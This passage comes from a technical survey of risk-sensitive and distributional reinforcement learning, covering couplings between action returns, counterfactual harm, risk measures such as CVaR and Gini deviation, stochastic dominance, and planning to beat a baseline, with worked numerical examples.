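$$M(i,j)=E\big[R_iR_j+\gamma R_i\,\mu(j')+\gamma R_j\,\mu(i')+\gamma^2M(i',j')\big],$$

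where μ is the mean return and M(i, j) is the average product of the returns from i and j. When i and j are the same, this is the earlier recursion for the second moment.

As with the moments of a single return, repeated updates are a contraction if errors in the products get less weight than errors in the means. Kaya and colleagues divide the errors in the products by 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.9. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the errors are at most e in the means and f in the products, one pass leaves the products off by at most 2γe + γ²f. At γ = 0.9, errors of 1 in the means and 20 in the products shrink to at most 0.9 and 1.8 + 16.2 = 18, both 90% of their original size.

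Products of three or more returns work the same way. For k returns,

$$M_k(i_1,\dots,i_k)=E\Big[\sum_{I\subseteq\{1,\dots,k\}}\gamma^{|I|}\prod_{l\notin I}R_{i_l}\;M_{|I|}(i'_I)\Big],$$

where each subset I picks out the returns that contribute their later part instead of their immediate reward, and M₀ = 1. These moments give the skewness and kurtosis of the gap, but the cost grows quickly. With 100 states and 4 actions there are 400 means, 160,000 products of pairs and 64 million products of triples.

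The gap is D = X − Y, so D² = X² + Y² − 2XY. Averaging this and subtracting the squared mean gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(D)=E[X^2]+E[Y^2]-2E[XY]-(E[X]-E[Y])^2=\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Y^2-2\rho\,\sigma_X\sigma_Y,$$

where σ denotes a standard deviation and ρ is the correlation between the returns. If the mean gap m is positive and v is the gap's variance, Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided bound derived earlier, shows that P(D ≤ 0) is at most v/(v + m²).

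Suppose the action's mean return is 2 higher than the baseline's, and both have a standard deviation of 3.

| Comparison | Variance | Bound on the chance of doing worse | Chance if returns are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance events, correlation −0.9 | 34.2 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Independent run of the baseline | 18 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Mean of the baseline | 9 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Same chance events, correlation 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

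An agent that assumes an action's return is independent of the baseline's would be far too pessimistic about an action whose return closely follows the baseline's, and too optimistic about one that does well when the baseline does badly.

The bound counts ties as failures, which matters when ties are common. Treatment 1 never harms anyone, but it makes no difference to 70% of patients, and its bound is 0.70. To count only harm, one can bound the chance that the gap is −1 or less, which is 1.3 below its mean of 0.3. The bounds are then 0.11 for treatment 1 and 0.20 for treatment 2, so the safer treatment ranks first.

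Kaya and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world where wind pushes the agent left whichever way it moves. The predicted means and variances of the gap agreed with simulations, and the simulated chance of doing worse never exceeded the bound. On the four Atari games, the estimated gap variance was close to the simulated one in Atlantis (1.03 times) and Pong (1.30 times), but almost four times too large in BattleZone and Boxing. Assuming independence gave variances 83 to 135 times too large. The researchers created the coupling by adding a shared random disturbance to the rewards, so these factors reflect the design of the test, not how strongly actions are coupled in ordinary Atari games.

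### Choosing actions in a JMDP

The recursion above is for a fixed policy. *Learning to Control Coupled-Dynamics Environments with Joint Markov Decision Processes* (Kaya, Pourghani and colleagues, 2026) extends it to an agent that improves its policy as it learns. The agent still picks the action with the highest mean, and the joint distribution shows how that action compares with the others. As in ordinary distributional learning, the joint distributions converge if only one policy is optimal, because the agent's choices eventually stop changing.

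When actions tie for the highest expected return, the estimated return distributions can fail to converge. In one test, one action paid 0 or 2 with equal chance and another always paid 1. When the choice alternated between them, the estimated distributions alternated too and never settled. The first two moments converge even with ties, as long as every way of breaking the ties leads to the same second moments.

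Exact calculations on a five-state chain and a 5 × 5 windy grid confirmed the theory. On the grid, a gust can delay the agent but never help it, so gusts lower the returns of several actions together, and the correlations between those returns are never negative.

A third experiment illustrates a practical point about coupling. Traffic can take a safe route, which always gives a reward of 1, or either of two mountain ridges, where the reward depends on the wind.

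| Probability | Left ridge | Right ridge | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | −4 | 2 |
| 40% | −4 | 8 | 2 |
| 10% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each ridge has a mean of 2.4 and does worse than the safe route half the time. Splitting the traffic equally between the ridges has the same mean but does worse than the safe route only 10% of the time. The planner's objective was the mean minus half the standard deviation, which is 1.42 for the equal split and 1 for the safe route. A planner that ignores the correlation between the ridges would calculate only 0.38 for the split and send all the traffic along the safe route. The benefit comes from using both ridges at once. Tossing a coin to send all the traffic over one ridge would still leave a 40% chance of −4.

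The last experiment used an inverted pendulum, whose angle and speed vary continuously. Neural networks trained on complete outcome tables estimated the covariances between actions better than networks trained on tables with the rows shuffled independently. Shuffling preserves each action's distribution but removes the coupling between actions, so the improvement must come from the shared randomness.

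### Fixing the coupling by axioms

Without a simulator or a causal model, an agent has only separate return distributions. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues, 2024) uses axioms to choose a coupling of these distributions. It defines the superiority of an action as the difference between the return after taking it and the return from following the policy. The first axiom is that the superiority must come from some coupling of the two return distributions. The second is that the superiority must not be random if the policy would have taken the same action anyway.

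Independence violates the second axiom. Suppose a policy's return has a standard deviation of 3. Comparing it with an independent run of itself gives a gap with a variance of 18, and for a continuous return the policy would appear to do worse than itself half the time. When the two distributions are identical, the only coupling that satisfies the axiom pairs each return with an equal one. Wiltzer and colleagues extend this to different distributions by pairing returns at the same quantile, the median with the median and the worst 1% with the worst 1%:

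$$\text{superiority at level } \tau \;=\; F_X^{-1}(\tau)-F_Y^{-1}(\tau),$$

where F⁻¹(τ) is the quantile at level τ, and τ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Strictly, the axiom settles only the case of identical distributions, but the quantile rule is a natural extension because it gives the gap the smallest possible variance.

The rule cannot determine what would really have happened. It pairs the 50% of patients who recover untreated with patients who recover under treatment, so it estimates zero harm from both treatments, which is wrong for treatment 2. For A and B, it selects the last row of the table of couplings, which has the highest chance of doing worse.

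Wiltzer and colleagues used the superiority for a different purpose, to help an agent tell actions apart when it makes decisions very often. Each action then lasts for such a short time h that it hardly affects the return. The differences between mean returns shrink in proportion to h, but the distances between return distributions can shrink more slowly, in proportion to √h, so they divided the superiority by √h. In simulated option trading, with results averaged over ten training runs and ten stocks, their agent earned more than QR-DQN and the other methods at all but the two lowest decision frequencies. This result is not evidence that the coupling describes what would have happened, because for any risk measure that is a weighted average of quantiles, the superiority ranks actions exactly as their separate return distributions do.

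### Penalising harm

Richens and colleagues argue that agents should consider the third comparison when they choose. They define the harm from an outcome as the expected amount by which the default action would have been better, given what happened. Before the agent acts, the expected harm is E[max(0, Y − X)] and the expected benefit is E[max(0, X − Y)], where X and Y are now the user's utilities under the action and the default. The expected benefit minus the expected harm equals the difference in expected utility. Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, and treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. Subtracting λ times the harm from the utility makes the agent prefer treatment 1 for any λ above zero.

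The choice of default also matters. One might compare a drug with a placebo to measure its harm, but standard medical practice is a more natural default for deciding whether a doctor was negligent.

Alice's assistant shows how penalising harm differs from penalising variance. Besides making the trade, the assistant can multiply her investment by up to 20 or cancel it and return 80 dollars. An agent that maximises the mean multiplies the investment by 20. An agent that penalises variance never makes the trade, whatever the penalty. It changes the size of the investment instead, or cancels it if the penalty is high enough. An agent that penalises harm multiplies the investment by 20 if λ is less than about 12 and makes the trade if λ is higher. The result for variance depends partly on the option to cancel for 80 dollars. Without that option, an agent with a variance penalty of 0.005 would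 make the trade, because the trade scores 60 and the best investment size scores 50.

Giving a lower score to deaths under treatment 2 works only while treatment 2 is the one that sometimes kills. If treatment 1 sometimes killed instead and treatment 2 were harmless, the recovery rates would be the same, but the agent would prefer the wrong treatment. Richens and colleagues prove a more general result. If the user's preferences depend enough on outcomes, any objective based only on the situation, the action and the actual outcome will make a needlessly harmful action optimal under some change in the environment.

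They also applied the penalty to a model of how the dose of the drug aripiprazole affects symptoms. With λ = 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day, and a lower dose could avoid 90% of the expected harm while giving up 2% of the average improvement. They assumed that the unexplained part of a patient's response would be the same at every dose. Outcome data from the trials can't confirm this, for the reason Kallus gives.

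### Objections to counterfactual harm

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, describe a case where penalising harm leads to an absurd choice. A player must fire either a gun with a 1/6 chance of death or one with a 1/7 chance, and the first gun is the default. If the two outcomes are independent, switching to the safer gun saves the player with probability 6/42 and kills a player who would have survived with probability 5/42. If a rule counts a death caused by the switch twice as much as a life saved, the value of switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the rule favours keeping the more dangerous gun. The same is true for any relative weight above 1.2.

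They propose treating the outcome of each gun as random even for a given person. The rule then compares the two survival probabilities, 6/7 and 5/6, before applying the asymmetric weights, and it recommends switching. They contrast this with two snakebite antidotes. The old one fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition, and the new one fails in the 1/7 who have an unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as with the guns, but switching now harms particular people whom the old antidote would have saved, so extra weight on harm is easier to defend.

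The absurd advice also depends on how the outcomes of the two games are coupled. Suppose a single random number between 0 and 1 decided both games, with death below 1/6 for the first gun and below 1/7 for the second. Then switching to the second gun could never kill a player who would have survived the first. It seems odd for the choice of gun to depend on whether the two cylinders spin separately, since the player will fire only one of them.

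*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes a different problem, which occurs with three or more options. It ranks the possible outcomes of tuberculosis from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects) and compares three hypothetical treatments.

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 (one in six), 4 (five in six) |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 (half), 5 (half) |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 (five in six), 6 (one in six) |

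Depending on the coupling, strong antibiotics give a better outcome than no treatment for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, and weak antibiotics give a better outcome than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3. But no treatment gives a better outcome than weak antibiotics for between 2/3 and 5/6. If the outcomes are independent, the three figures are 58%, 58% and 69%. A doctor who always switched to the treatment more likely to help than to harm could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment.

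This circle can arise for any agent that ranks actions by their chance of doing worse than one another, because the baseline changes with each comparison. If the agent compares every action with one fixed default, each action gets a single number, so the ranking can't be circular, although a different default may produce a different ranking. The choice of default still matters if the agent measures the size of harm instead of its probability. If the rank numbers are utilities, all three treatments have a mean of 3.5, so the expected benefit and harm of any switch are equal, and a penalty on harm favours whichever treatment is already in use.

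Sawant and Stensrud prefer a definition they call interventionist harm, under which a treatment is harmful only if its expected utility is lower than that of the current treatment. Ranking treatments by expected utility never produces a cycle and requires only the separate outcome distribution for each treatment, but the ranking depends on the utilities chosen. They give one set of utilities that puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and another that reverses the order. Under this definition, the two treatments in the example of Richens and colleagues are equally good, so it doesn't capture the view that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one.

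### Replies to the critics

One defence of counterfactual reasoning is that it can reveal harm that averages miss. In Mueller and Pearl's example, a drug reduced deaths among men by 28 percentage points on average. By combining a randomised trial with data on men who chose whether to take the drug, they showed that 21% of all men would die if they took it but live if they did not. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that averages reveal the same harm if one groups the men by what they would have chosen. Among the 30% who would not have taken the drug, it raised the death rate by 70 percentage points, which amounts to 21% of all men.

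They prove that this agreement holds generally for outcomes with two values, such as life and death. In the settings they consider, the data show that a treatment harms someone exactly when they show that it lowers the average outcome in some identifiable group. The result is about detecting harm, not how much harm occurs. Recovery rates alone would reveal no harm from treatment 2 by either method, although it kills one patient in ten who would have lived.

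Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, answer the charge that penalising harm is incoherent. They define an outcome as the full list of what would happen under each option, not only what actually happens. Preferences based on expected counterfactual utility then satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the classical axioms of expected utility, including transitivity. The same preferences may seem to change with the options on offer to someone who looks only at actual outcomes. This defence shows that penalising harm can be consistent, but not that it is wise, since a consistent player could still keep the more dangerous gun.

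Koch and colleagues also identify a class of counterfactual utilities that data can evaluate exactly. These utilities are additive, meaning that each is a sum of separate scores for the potential outcomes, so its average depends only on the distribution of each outcome on its own. The rule in the roulette example gives −1 to a death caused by switching, +0.5 to a life saved and 0 when the choice makes no difference. It is not additive, because no sum of separate scores for the two outcomes can produce these scores in all four cases. Its average therefore depends on the coupling, and an agent following such a rule needs a simulator, a causal model or bounds like those of Kallus.

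## Which summary of the return distribution should an agent optimise?

An agent that knows the return distribution of every action still needs a rule for choosing an action. Most rules turn each distribution into one number and pick the action with the best number. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, note that the typical measure is an expectation, a variance or a probability alone, and argue that the right measure depends on the application. Actions A and B from the first section show how much the choice of measure can matter. The baseline is again a guaranteed return of 10.5.

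### Six measures, two actions

The mean minus a variance penalty is E[G] − λVar(G), where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. It penalises returns above the mean as much as returns equally far below it, so A and B both score 11 − 9λ.

The exponential (or entropic) utility is

$$U_\beta(G) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln E\big[e^{-\beta G}\big],$$

where β > 0 is the aversion to risk. For small β it is roughly the mean, minus β/2 times the variance, plus β²/6 times the third central moment, so it penalises left skew. For large β it ignores almost everything except the lowest possible return. At β = 1, A scores 4.3 and B scores 10.1.

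Value at risk (VaR) is the highest level that the return reaches with at least a chosen probability. It ignores how far returns fall below that level. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives an example with two robot controllers. The first has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, and the second has a cost of 1, 1.99 or 10¹⁰, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% in each case. For costs, VaR is the lowest level that is exceeded with at most a chosen probability. If that probability is 30%, VaR is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so an agent that minimises VaR picks the second.

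Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_\tau(G)\,d\tau,$$

where q_τ is the quantile at level τ. It ignores all returns outside that fraction.

The last two measures refer to the baseline b directly. They are the familiar shortfall probability, P(G < b), and the expected shortfall below the baseline, E[max(b − G, 0)], which ignores how far good returns exceed the baseline. (In finance, "expected shortfall" is often another name for CVaR, which is a different quantity.)

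| Measure | A | B | Certain 10.5 | Better of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.5 | tie |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.1 | 10.41 | 10.65 | 10.5 | B |
| VaR, level that 80% of returns reach | 12 | 10 | 10.5 | A |
| VaR, level that 95% of returns reach | 2 | 10 | 10.5 | B |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 2 | 10 | 10.5 | B |
| Shortfall probability (lower is better) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | A |
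| Expected shortfall below 10.5 (lower is better) | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0 | B |

The shortfall probability measures how often an action does worse than the baseline, but not by how much. If A's low payoff were −1,000 instead of 2, its shortfall probability would still be 10%. VaR, here the level that 90% of returns reach, has the same limitation because it is at least 10.5 exactly when the shortfall probability is at most 10%.

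The parameters matter as much as the choice of measure. VaR ranks A and B in opposite orders at the 80% and 95% levels. CVaR ranks B higher for any worst fraction below one half, but ranks A higher over the worst 80% of outcomes, where A averages 10.75 and B averages 10.

An agent that minimised only one kind of shortfall, whichever it was, would always choose the baseline, which has no shortfall, so its objective must also reward a higher mean. If the objective is the mean minus λ times the expected shortfall, B is best for λ below 1.11, the baseline is best above that, and A is never chosen. If the penalty is λ times the shortfall probability instead, A is best for λ below 5 and B is never chosen.

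### Coherent risk measures

In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four axioms for measuring financial risk. Majumdar and Pavone explain them with an imaginary agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's random costs:

- Monotonicity: if one robot never costs more than another, its deposit is no larger.
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost of c raises the deposit by c.
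- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: two robots together need no larger a deposit than the two separately.

A measure that satisfies all four axioms is coherent. The last two together imply convexity, so splitting a stake between two actions is never riskier than the average of their risks. The table shows which measures have each property, with the sign flipped for measures where higher is better. For expected shortfall, the baseline has to scale with the returns.

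| Measure | Monotone | Translation invariant | Homogeneous | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus variance penalty | no | yes | no | yes |
| Exponential utility | yes | yes | no | yes |
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shortfall probability | yes | no | no | no |
| Expected shortfall below the baseline | yes | no | yes | yes |

Majumdar and Pavone list the variance penalty as failing translation invariance too, but this is a mistake, because a guaranteed extra cost raises the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged.

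Action A shows why VaR is not convex. Suppose an agent puts half its stake on each of two independent copies of A. Its return is then 12 with probability 81%, 7 with probability 18% and 2 with probability 1%. The level that 85% of returns reach drops from 12 to 7, and the chance of less than 10.5 rises from 10% to 19%, so diversification scores worse on both measures. CVaR over the worst 10% improves from 2 to 6.5. Acerbi and Tasche proved that CVaR is coherent in general, as *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) reports. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

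Every coherent measure equals the highest expected cost across some set of probability distributions over outcomes. For CVaR over the worst 10%, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the probability of each outcome by at most ten. For A, the worst of these raises the chance of the payoff of 2 from 10% to 100%. Coherent measures therefore also protect an agent against errors in its probabilities if the true distribution is in the set. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) lists entropic value at risk as another coherent measure. It is the highest return r for which Chernoff's bound limits the chance of a return of r or less to α.

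Coherence excludes some measures but doesn't determine which of the rest to use. The mean is coherent, and so is CVaR over the worst 80%, under which A is preferable. The axioms are also open to dispute. Someone might toss a coin for $1 but refuse to for $10,000, which conflicts with positive homogeneity. Majumdar and Pavone themselves question subadditivity for low-level control. If a humanoid robot's cost is the sum of a penalty for leaning and a penalty for looking away from its target, it is unclear what running the two "separately" would mean.

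### A variance penalty can reject an action that is never worse

Monotonicity is the hardest axiom to give up, and a variance penalty violates it. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first therefore has a lower cost under one disturbance and the same cost under the others. Its mean cost plus variance is 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75, while the second controller's is 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375. An agent that minimises this sum picks the second controller, because the first one's lower cost under that one disturbance raises the variance by more than it reduces the mean.

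The same thing happens with a free lottery ticket that pays 10 one time in ten. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 9, so an agent with λ = 0.2 scores it at −0.8 and turns it down. For any positive λ, the agent refuses the ticket if the prize is large enough. Penalising the standard deviation instead doesn't help, because the ticket's score is then 1 − 3λ, which is negative for λ above one third.

Counting only deviations below the mean helps. The semi-deviation is the square root of the average squared deviation, with every deviation above the mean set to zero. For the ticket it is 0.95, so the agent accepts for any λ up to 1. The mean minus λ times the semi-deviation is coherent for any λ between 0 and 1. It also distinguishes A from B, whose semi-deviations are 2.85 and 0.95.

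### Giving up rewards after a lucky start

If an agent is penalised for variance in its total reward over several steps, it may respond to unexpectedly large early rewards by deliberately seeking losses later, to bring its total back towards the average (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011, *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*).

In a simple case from one of their proofs, the first reward is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the agent may then take or decline a further reward of 1. If it always takes the further reward, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it declines only after a first reward of 1, its total is always 1, with zero variance. An agent whose variance penalty λ is above 2 therefore declines. This doesn't protect it from bad outcomes, because the total is at least 1 either way. An agent with a monotone measure would never strictly prefer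 to decline.

One proposed remedy is to penalise the variance of the reward at a single step instead of the variance of the total. In this example the per-step variance is 0.19 if the agent always takes the reward and 0.25 if it declines after a lucky start, so the agent has no reason to decline. But per-step variance counts predictable differences between rewards as risk. *An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a maze where every step on a safe route gives a reward of −1 and the goal gives a fixed bonus. The return on this route is certain, yet raising the bonus from 10 to 20 raises the per-step variance from 10 to 36.4.

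A common way to optimise this objective is to replace each reward r with r − λr² + 2λry, where y is the current average reward per step. With λ = 0.1, a goal reward of 20 becomes −20 + 4y. Early in training y is often negative, so the agent learns to avoid the goal.

### Gini deviation

Luo and colleagues propose the Gini deviation instead, which is half the average distance between two independent returns from the same policy:

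$$\mathrm{GD}(G) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\,|G_1 - G_2|.$$

Squaring the distance inside the average would give the variance. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the mean and the Gini deviation by ten, but the variance by 100. Squared returns also make learning unstable, because the agent improves its policy by estimating the gradient of the objective from sampled runs, and with a variance penalty a few runs with large returns can dominate the estimate.

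The Gini deviation is also a weighted average of quantiles, which gives

$$E[G] - \lambda\,\mathrm{GD}(G) = \int_0^1 q_\tau(G)\,(1 + \lambda - 2\lambda\tau)\,d\tau.$$

The weights fall from 1 + λ on the lowest returns to 1 − λ on the highest. If λ is at most 1, no weight is negative, so the measure is monotone, and in fact coherent. At λ = 1 it equals the expected return of the worse of two independent runs. Above 1, the highest returns have negative weights and the problem with the lottery ticket can come back.

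Luo and colleagues tested the idea in the maze. The short route crosses a cell that gives a reward of −15, −1 or 13 with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%, and the long route is safe. With a goal reward of 20, a standard variance-penalty method also did well. Doubling the goal reward leaves the variance of the safe route at zero, but all three methods based on the variance of the return did worse after the change, and a per-step method stopped finding the safe route. In a simulated Moon landing with random bonuses and penalties on the right half of the ground, the Gini agent collected about as much reward as a risk-neutral agent and landed on the left more often. None of the variance methods learned a reasonable policy there. On simulated robots, the per-step method did well when the noise came from a fixed region. When the noise shrank as the robot moved forward, only the Gini agent clearly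 learned to move forward.

*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to nine measures of spread, with ten training runs for each. In the landing task, agents that penalised the Gini deviation, the semi-deviation, the mean absolute deviation or the CVaR deviation (the mean minus CVaR) landed on the safe side more than 80% of the time. Agents that penalised the standard deviation did so less than 60% of the time. The Gini and CVaR deviations were the most reliable across tasks, while variance and semi-variance were unstable throughout.

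These experiments mainly show which penalties are easy to optimise. Most of the added noise was symmetric, so the same route was best under every sensible measure of spread. The Gini deviation avoids several defects of variance but, like variance, it is the same for a distribution and its mirror image, so it does not capture skewness. It is 0.9 for both A and B, whereas the CVaR deviation at the 10% level is 9 for A and 1 for B.

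### Penalising only surprises

Vadori and colleagues instead object that variance mixes two sources of randomness. They split the return into its mean, a predictable part and a "chaotic" part. The chaotic part is the sum of the differences between each reward and its expected value given the current state and action. The running total of these differences is a martingale, a process whose next change is zero on average whatever has happened so far. The predictable part comes from moving between states whose expected rewards differ.

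In their example, the agent is equally likely to be in either of two states at every step, whatever it does. One state offers 2 or 4, and the other offers 8 or 10. Always taking the larger reward earns 7 per step on average, with a variance of 9. Taking 4 and 8 earns 6, with a variance of 4. An agent with a variance penalty above λ = 0.2 therefore takes 8 instead of 10. The chaotic part is zero for both policies, so an agent that penalises only the variance of that part takes the 10. In a portfolio problem, raising the penalty on ordinary variance reduced investment in both the risky and the risk-free asset, while raising the penalty on chaotic variance reduced investment only in the risky one.

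This approach can miss real risks. Suppose action A gives no immediate reward but leads to a state with a reward of 12 (90% probability) or a state with a reward of 2 (10%). Each reward is certain once the agent reaches the state, so the chaotic part is zero. The one-step delay therefore removes the whole penalty, although the agent still has a 10% chance of falling below 10.5.

### Expectiles and prospect theory

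Expectiles, which appeared earlier as something a distributional agent can learn, can also serve as an objective. The expectile at level τ is the number e for which

$$\tau\,E[\max(G-e,0)] = (1-\tau)\,E[\max(e-G,0)].$$

The 10% expectile is 7 for A and 10.12 for B. It exceeds a baseline if the expected gain over that baseline is more than nine times the expected shortfall below it, so it accounts for both the frequency and the size of shortfalls. Expectiles are coherent for levels up to 50%. Patel, Gupte and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* that expectiles are the only coherent measures that are elicitable, which means an agent can estimate them by minimising an average loss over samples.

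Cumulative prospect theory models human choices. It measures gains and losses from a reference point, gives losses extra weight and distorts probabilities, typically by exaggerating small ones. In *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) compare two bets. The first has a 95% chance of paying €20, and the second has a 51% chance of paying €50 and a 44% chance of losing €5. Both otherwise pay nothing. The second has the higher mean, €23.30 against €19, but under standard settings of the theory the first has the higher value, 11.07 against 10.19. Most people also choose the first. This match is a reason to use the theory when an agent should act as its user would, but it doesn't show that the user's choice is wise.

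### Stochastic dominance

Some actions can be compared without choosing a measure. One action first-order dominates another if its shortfall probability is no higher for any baseline and lower for at least one. Everyone who prefers more to less and maximises expected utility ranks the dominant action at least as high as the other. The free lottery ticket first-order dominates having no ticket.

Second-order dominance makes the same comparison using the expected shortfall instead of the shortfall probability. The ranking then holds for every expected-utility maximiser who also dislikes risk, and for CVaR at every level. A guaranteed payoff of 11 second-order dominates both A and B. VaR and the shortfall probability can reverse this ranking, because 80% of A's returns are at least 12, which is more than the guaranteed 11. An action can't second-order dominate another if its mean, or its mean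 minus its Gini deviation, is lower. Luo and colleagues trace this quick test to work by Yitzhaki in 1982.

| Baseline | P(A falls short) | P(B falls short) | Expected shortfall of A | Expected shortfall of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 10.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Neither A nor B dominates the other in either sense, because both rankings change with the baseline. But B's expected squared shortfall is no higher than A's at any baseline. This is third-order dominance, so every expected-utility maximiser who is risk-averse and prudent ranks B at least as high as A.

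First-order dominance depends only on each return's own distribution, so it doesn't limit how often an action does worse than a random baseline when the same chance events determine both returns. Suppose the baseline pays the number rolled on a die, and the action pays 6.1 on a roll of 1 and 0.9 less than the number rolled otherwise. The action's possible payoffs are 1.1, 2.1 and so on up to 6.1, all equally likely, so it dominates the baseline even though it pays less on five of the six possible rolls.

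## Can an agent plan to maximise its chance of beating a baseline?

An agent that acts over many steps usually has far too many possible policies to score one by one. To maximise expected return, it can instead use dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step and keeping the best action in each state. This works because the best way to continue doesn't depend on the rewards it has already collected. When the agent is maximising its chance of reaching a baseline, those rewards can change the best action, but it can still plan exactly by keeping track of how much more return it needs.

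### Why the best score at every step can fail

*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a two-step game. At each step, the agent chooses between a sure loss of 5 and a gamble that gains 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 otherwise. There is no discounting, and the objective is CVaR over the worst 10% of totals.

At the last step, the gamble scores −10, so an agent that looks only at the remaining return takes the sure loss of 5. Given that choice, gambling at the first step scores −15 and the sure loss scores −10. The agent therefore takes the sure loss twice and always ends with −10. Gambling twice gives 200 (81%), 90 (18%) or −20 (1%). The worst 10% then consists of 1 percentage point at −20 and 9 at 90, which average 79. (The paper's table has 7.9, because it omits the division by 0.1.)

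According to Zhou and colleagues, several distributional algorithms, including a risk-sensitive version of IQN, choose actions in this step-by-step way. These algorithms learn return distributions as usual but pick the action with the best risk score instead of the best mean. Zhou and colleagues prove that such updates are not guaranteed to find the best policy unless the risk measure is essentially the mean. Their own algorithm learns a separate return distribution for each history of states and actions, counting the rewards already collected as part of the return. This removes the error, but the number of histories grows quickly with the length of the task.

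### Static and nested objectives

A static objective applies the risk measure once, to the total return from the start. A nested (or dynamic) objective applies a risk measure ρ at every step, to the next reward plus the discounted score of the next state:

$$V(s) = \max_a \rho\big(R + \gamma V(S')\big).$$

A nested objective has a Bellman equation by design, and the step-by-step agent in the game does maximise nested CVaR. But a nested score can be hard to relate to the total return. Nested CVaR gives two gambles a score of −20, because it takes the worst 10% of the second gamble and then the worst 10% of the first. Ten such gambles would score −100, an outcome that has a one in ten billion chance of happening. In finance, *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) treats the static measure of a one-period portfolio and the nested measures of a rebalanced one as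 parallel formulations, neither of which reduces to the other.

Static objectives have a different problem, called time inconsistency. The best plan at the start may no longer look best to an agent that later applies the same measure to only the remaining steps. Suppose the agent in the game plans to gamble twice and loses 10 on the first gamble. If it recalculates CVaR for the last step alone, it takes the sure loss and ends with −15. Under the original plan, it would gamble again and have a 90% chance of ending with 90.

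A designer who cares about the overall result, such as whether a mission succeeds, has reason to prefer the static objective. The agent then needs a way to remember the original plan's goal during the task.

### Adding the return still needed to the state

Suppose the agent wants a return of at least b. After a reward of r, it needs a return of

$$b' = \frac{b - r}{\gamma}$$

from the next state onward. At γ = 0.9, for example, an agent that needs 12 and receives 3 now needs 10, because only 90% of the later return counts. The recursion for shortfall probabilities in the section on return distributions used the same update for a fixed policy. To plan, the agent also picks the best action at each step:

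$$F^*(s,b) = \min_a E\big[F^*\big(S',\,(b-R)/\gamma\big)\big],$$

where F* is the lowest achievable shortfall probability. At the end of the task, F* is 1 if b is still above zero and 0 otherwise.

This is an ordinary MDP whose state is the pair (s, b). The agent's only penalty is 1, received at the end if it is still short of the baseline. Its expected penalty is the shortfall probability, so the standard methods for expected values apply.

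Suppose the target is a total reward of 12 and there is no discounting. In the first step, the agent chooses between a sure 6 and a coin toss that gives 7 or 4. In the last step, it chooses between a sure 5 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise.

| Collected so far | Still needed | Chance of reaching 12 with the sure 5 | Chance with the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 100% | 40% |
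| 6 | 6 | 0% | 40% |
| 4 | 8 | 0% | 40% |

An agent with 7 takes the sure 5 and is certain to reach the target. An agent with 4 takes the gamble, which has a mean of only 4 but a 40% chance of reaching the target. Working backwards, the agent calculates that the coin toss at the first step gives a 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70% chance of reaching the target, while the sure 6 gives 40%. It therefore tosses the coin.

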